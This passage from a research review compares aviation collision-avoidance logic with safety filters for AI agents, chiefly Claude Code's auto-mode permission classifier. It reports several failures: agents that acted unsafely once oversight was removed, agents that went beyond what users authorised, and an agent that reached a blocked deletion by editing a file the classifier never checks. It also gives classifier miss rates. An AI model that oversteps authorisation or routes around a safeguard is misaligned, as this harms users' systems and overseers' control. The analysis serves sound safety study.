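An outside filter matters less if the agent itself becomes more careful when more is at stake. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this by editing records of agents at work, one feature at a time. An edit might make the content more harmful, increase the number of people affected, remove a confirmation step or make the action irreversible. Each of 20 models then produced the next thought and action, and a panel of three language models judged whether the action was safe.

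When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the five leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was no safe way, and the agent should have stopped or proposed something else, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases. In these harder cases, the average rate of unsafe actions across a selection of models was 38% after edits to the intensity of the harm, 57% after edits to its scale, and 60% after edits to oversight. The three groups contain different scenarios, so the differences in rates don't prove that models are more sensitive to intensity than to scale.

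Comparing the same scenario before and after an edit is more reliable. Of the actions that were safe in the original, 14 of 78 (18%) became unsafe when more people or things were affected, and 45 of 86 (52%) became unsafe when oversight was removed. An agent that weighed severity properly should almost never switch from a safe action to an unsafe one. Some of the 14 changes could be due to chance, since the model writes a new answer each time. The counts also leave out actions that went from unsafe to safe, so they can't show whether affecting more people or things made the models more or less careful overall.

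The oversight result is too large to dismiss, but some of the labels are debatable. In one scenario, a user wants to send customers' contact details to a marketing agency. Eight of the nine models shown acted safely in the original version. In the edited version, the user approves the sharing in advance and is then unavailable, and all nine models sent the file. Shang and colleagues count sending it as unsafe, though an employee might reasonably treat the advance approval as permission.

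Of 447 unsafe actions after edits to scale or oversight, 99 followed a thought that explicitly mentioned the risk, so recognising a risk did not guarantee a safe action. This is a good reason to have a separate filter act on the score, instead of relying on the agent to score its own action and respond to the result.

### Whether the score is a probability

FinHarness's scores, the costs of Pan and colleagues, and ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3 can't be read as calibrated probabilities. CASEL's probabilities can, but only because the simulator reveals which calls failed.

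Language models can produce good estimates when they have many comparable results to work from. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models estimated how often an agent would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, after seeing how other agents had done. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, but *Scalable Delphi* warns against treating the panels' stated ranges as calibrated intervals. Rare harms also have no comparable record of past results for models to work from.

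Agents seem to do worse when they judge their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents for their probability of success before, during and after software tasks, and found that they were overconfident. Models also have trouble putting risks into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for expressing likelihoods, but most models did poorly, and no model scored above 0.40 for expressing uncertainty.

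Calibration can correct overconfidence if there are outcomes to calibrate against. For language-model agents, the outcome is often a label from another model acting as a judge. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) uses such labels to calibrate the probability that a user needs help. Its correction turns a raw 90% into about 66%, which may be closer to the judge's labels but no closer to what users need. The choice of labels matters a great deal. The original training labels marked 88% of cases as needing help, while the judge marked 55% of its training events.

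When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can distort estimates of its probability. Shang and colleagues found that their judges' safety labels matched people's in 78.6% of 84 audited cases, and in 97.4% of those where all five judges in the audit gave the same label. Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions are harmful and that a judge is right 97.4% of the time on harmful and harmless actions alike. It will label 4.5% of actions harmful, and more than half of those labels will be wrong. At 78.6% accuracy, it will label 22.5% harmful, and a risk predictor trained on these labels could match them perfectly and still overstate the risk elevenfold. People would need to check a sample of the judge's labels, including some actions it labeled safe, before converting its scores into probabilities of harm.

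## Deployed systems in aircraft and in a coding agent

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which aviation regulators have accepted, advises pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It compares the expected penalties of several actions. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, allows or blocks the agent's actions, such as running a command, one at a time.

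### From rules to a table of costs

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS II. It projects the paths of its own aircraft and a nearby one, assuming both keep a constant velocity. If they would pass too close, it works out whether climbing or descending would separate them more, then advises the weakest manoeuvre in that direction that keeps them far enough apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and their pilots followed its advice. But TCAS gives many needless alerts in busy airspace, and its rules are hard to change. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) notes that it contains "heuristic rules whose justification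 has been lost".

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of the relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical rate, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The candidate actions are to give no advisory or to give one of the possible advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

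Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment when the aircraft would meet. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. In a state where the other aircraft is very close, giving no advisory leaves a 1% risk of collision, and advising a climb leaves 0.1%. The expected penalty is 100 without an advisory and 10 + 10 = 20 with a climb, so the system advises a climb. One second earlier, there is a 10% chance of reaching that state and a 90% chance that the aircraft will pass safely. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 20 = 2, less than the penalty of 10 for any advisory, so the system waits.

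If the designers raised the penalty for a collision to 1 million, waiting would have an expected penalty of 0.10 × 1,010 = 101. An early climb that left a collision risk of 0.001% would have an expected penalty of only 20, so the system would alert a second sooner, and nine in ten of these alerts would be unnecessary. An expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that engineers could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time. Pilots would probably stop trusting such a system.

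Katz and colleagues show that when neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision, the best choice in the table is to give no advisory, because an advisory would add a penalty without helping. The absence of an alert therefore doesn't guarantee a low risk. Waiting is also the best choice in the table when two aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude, until it becomes clearer which one will end up above the other.

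In flight, sensors measure the state only approximately. ACAS X looks up each advisory's cost in many possible states, weights the costs by how likely each state is, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. If there are several other aircraft, it judges each advisory by its highest cost against any one of them. It also adds costs for factors the lookup table leaves out, such as descending near the ground.

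### A given model instead of trial and error

Computers calculated the ACAS X table before any flight, using dynamic programming on a given model. The system does not learn by trial and error, and the table doesn't change with experience in the air. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve counts dynamic programming as a reinforcement learning method because it also maximises reward. Calculating the table in advance means no aircraft has to come near a collision for the system to learn, but the table's values are only as good as the model.

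The designers also had to choose the weights. They spent 15 months alternately simulating encounters and adjusting the logic. Regulators, manufacturers, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions take part in the committees that set standards for such systems. According to Katz and colleagues, designers can ask these groups about their preferences to infer how they want to balance safety against needless alerts. Two flight-test campaigns with 279 scripted encounters, and nine months of flights across the United States, led to further changes in the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

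Stroeve reports that the published standard for ACAS Xa leaves out the decision model and the reward function. Anyone with the 80-megabyte table can test its advice, but readers of the standard can't tell how many needless alerts the designers considered equivalent to one collision.

### Simulated safety and the pilot's response

Stroeve compared the two systems in four sets of 50,000 simulated encounters. Without an avoidance manoeuvre, each encounter would have brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With perfect sensors and standard pilot responses, both systems prevented practically all near collisions between aircraft flying straight. When aircraft turned or changed their vertical rate, there were considerably fewer near collisions with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II.

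The encounters were not weighted by how often they happen, so these results don't measure the collision rate in real airspace. Katz and colleagues write that experience with TCAS allowed the designers of ACAS X to reduce unwanted alerts "dramatically", but they don't give a figure.

The pilots' behaviour mattered much more than the choice of system. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisory. A slow response from that same pilot led to a near collision, because the pilot had only just begun to follow the first advisory when ACAS Xa reversed it. In the earlier paper *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer if designers optimise the logic for pilots who always respond as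 expected.

Stroeve also found signs that the designers had tuned ACAS Xa too closely to their simulations. The usual method simulates each encounter without altimeter errors and then adds an error to the final separation, but an altimeter error can also change the advisory. When Stroeve included the errors during the encounter, the estimated probability of a near collision rose by 6% to 8% for TCAS II and by 10% to 63% for ACAS Xa, except in straight encounters, where it stayed at about zero.

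Part of this gap may exist because the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a lower starting risk. But when vertical rates changed, sensor errors contributed more to the total risk under ACAS Xa than under TCAS II, so the concern seems justified.

### Checking every point in the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used mathematical proof instead of random encounters. They proved in which situations an advisory cannot lead to a near collision if the pilot obeys it, then checked the advice at all 648.6 billion points in a development version's table against those results. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% of points were either safe or had no safe alternative. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory could have been safer.

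The 2.3% can't be read as a probability of failure, because aircraft reach some points far more often than others and the table has more closely spaced points where danger is greater. Some of the 15 billion points are false alarms, because the proof assumed the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct it seconds later. The 97.7% is just as hard to interpret, since it combines safe points with hopeless ones. The proof also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

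The method found real faults. In one case, an aircraft was about to climb safely through another's altitude when the table issued an advisory not to climb. The aircraft levelled off and had a near collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began improving.

According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS Xa had an industry standard and a technical order from the US Federal Aviation Administration by October 2025, but regulators still required TCAS. The researchers expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X is introduced. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as intended. Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to develop ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters.

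### The permission classifier in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a language model decides whether to approve each action instead.

Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before it decides. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

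When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Unlike CASEL, the classifier doesn't output a probability or a severity, so nobody can check its calibration.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" set contained real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

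| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

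The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. If subtle actions are harder for both people and the classifier to detect, the true miss rate is higher.

### Comparing the classifier with people

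Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect because the vendor had changed only the text on the screen. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

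The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

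This is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but it probably exaggerates the difference for careful users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, which may have helped the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials tested the classifier much less thoroughly than they tested the people.

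Anthropic also looked at the severity of harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It included only sessions from users who had agreed to share data. A language model graded the harm from 0 to 10. A 0 meant a fully reversible local change, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

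Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged twice as many harmless auto-mode sessions, the 2.4% would fall by almost half without any reduction in harm.

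### A much higher miss rate in outside tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each simulated environment contained similar targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another user's job. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a forbidden target, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

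Many actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without checking them. Of the 142 forbidden actions, 51 were file edits of this kind. The classifier saw the other 91 and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it saw.

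Ji and colleagues' samples and labels both differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic used real actions that a person had refused or flagged. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and set a fixed rule for which ones the agent could change, based on the ticket, the owner and the part of the system. A language model applied this rule to each action, and a person agreed with the model in 44 of 50 cases. Ji and colleagues note that their rates are not directly comparable with the 17%.

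*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer models and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. Many of the missed actions therefore broke rules that the classifier could not have known.

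| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Source of the label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 52 | Refused or flagged in real sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 | Commands chosen as dangerous | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | Fixed rule about targets | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | 91 | Fixed rule about targets | 70% |
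| Yang and colleagues | 24 | Fixed rule about targets | 54% |

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate on the same 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. These are best-case results, because the added rules came from the answer key. The classifier's miss rate also varies between rounds. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16, and the starting figure of 67% corresponds to the 16.

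A low miss rate can also be misleading. With a stronger model as the classifier, Claude Code missed only one of the 24 actions, but the model had refused every request in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The outside tests show that the 17% can't be applied to vague requests, though they don't refute Anthropic's figures. A user who writes "clean up the old branches" without saying whose should expect much less protection.

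### What only field use can reveal

A simulation contains only the behaviour its designers put into it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed instructions from air traffic control that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Under current procedures, pilots are to follow the advisory when the two conflict. TCAS also broadcasts every advisory it gives, and years of recordings of these broadcasts showed where ordinary traffic patterns triggered needless alerts.

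A test of single commands also does not measure how people use Claude Code. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was often no review. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

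Field records are much less useful for measuring rare disasters. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, with more than 75 million hours flown each year. By the rule of three, even if every jet had ACAS X, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below today's would take about 26 years without a collision.

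### The missing outcomes of blocked actions

When a filter blocks a command, nobody finds out whether the command would have done harm, so the share of harmful commands it stops can't be worked out from its records alone. Suppose auto mode blocks 100 commands in a month and allows three that cause damage. If five of the blocked commands would also have caused damage, it stopped five of eight harmful commands, or 63%. If 50 would have, it stopped 50 of 53, or 94%.

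The gap matters most when engineers want to improve the filter. As with learned risk predictors, overestimates of risk tend to last, because a needless block looks the same as one that prevented harm. A company can test a classifier on commands that ran before deployment, since their results are known, but those records become outdated as agents and users change. People can also judge whether each block was justified, but their labels are opinions about the risk rather than observed outcomes.

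Engineers can partly solve this problem for collision avoidance by simulating the same encounter with and without the advisory. They calculate a risk ratio by dividing the probability of a near collision when the system is used by the probability when it isn't. Real pilots also sometimes ignore an advisory, which shows what happens without the manoeuvre. These cases are probably not typical, since a pilot may ignore an alert because they can see the other aircraft and know it isn't a threat.

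A sandbox can supply the missing outcome for some commands. The system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs a command in a sandbox and reports its effects before deciding whether to allow it. In two tests, auto mode allowed exactly the commands the user had asked for, but one overwrote source code and the other deleted three database tables. The sandbox report revealed the damage in both cases, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

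The same trial could show whether a blocked command was harmless. It works less well when the harm would occur outside the sandbox, as when an agent emails a customer list to a stranger. Letting a random sample of blocked actions run would show what happens in those cases. The adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues do something similar by letting an agent ignore them on 5% of its steps. Running blocked actions is reasonable when they affect only a scratch file, but hardly when they affect a live database or an airliner.
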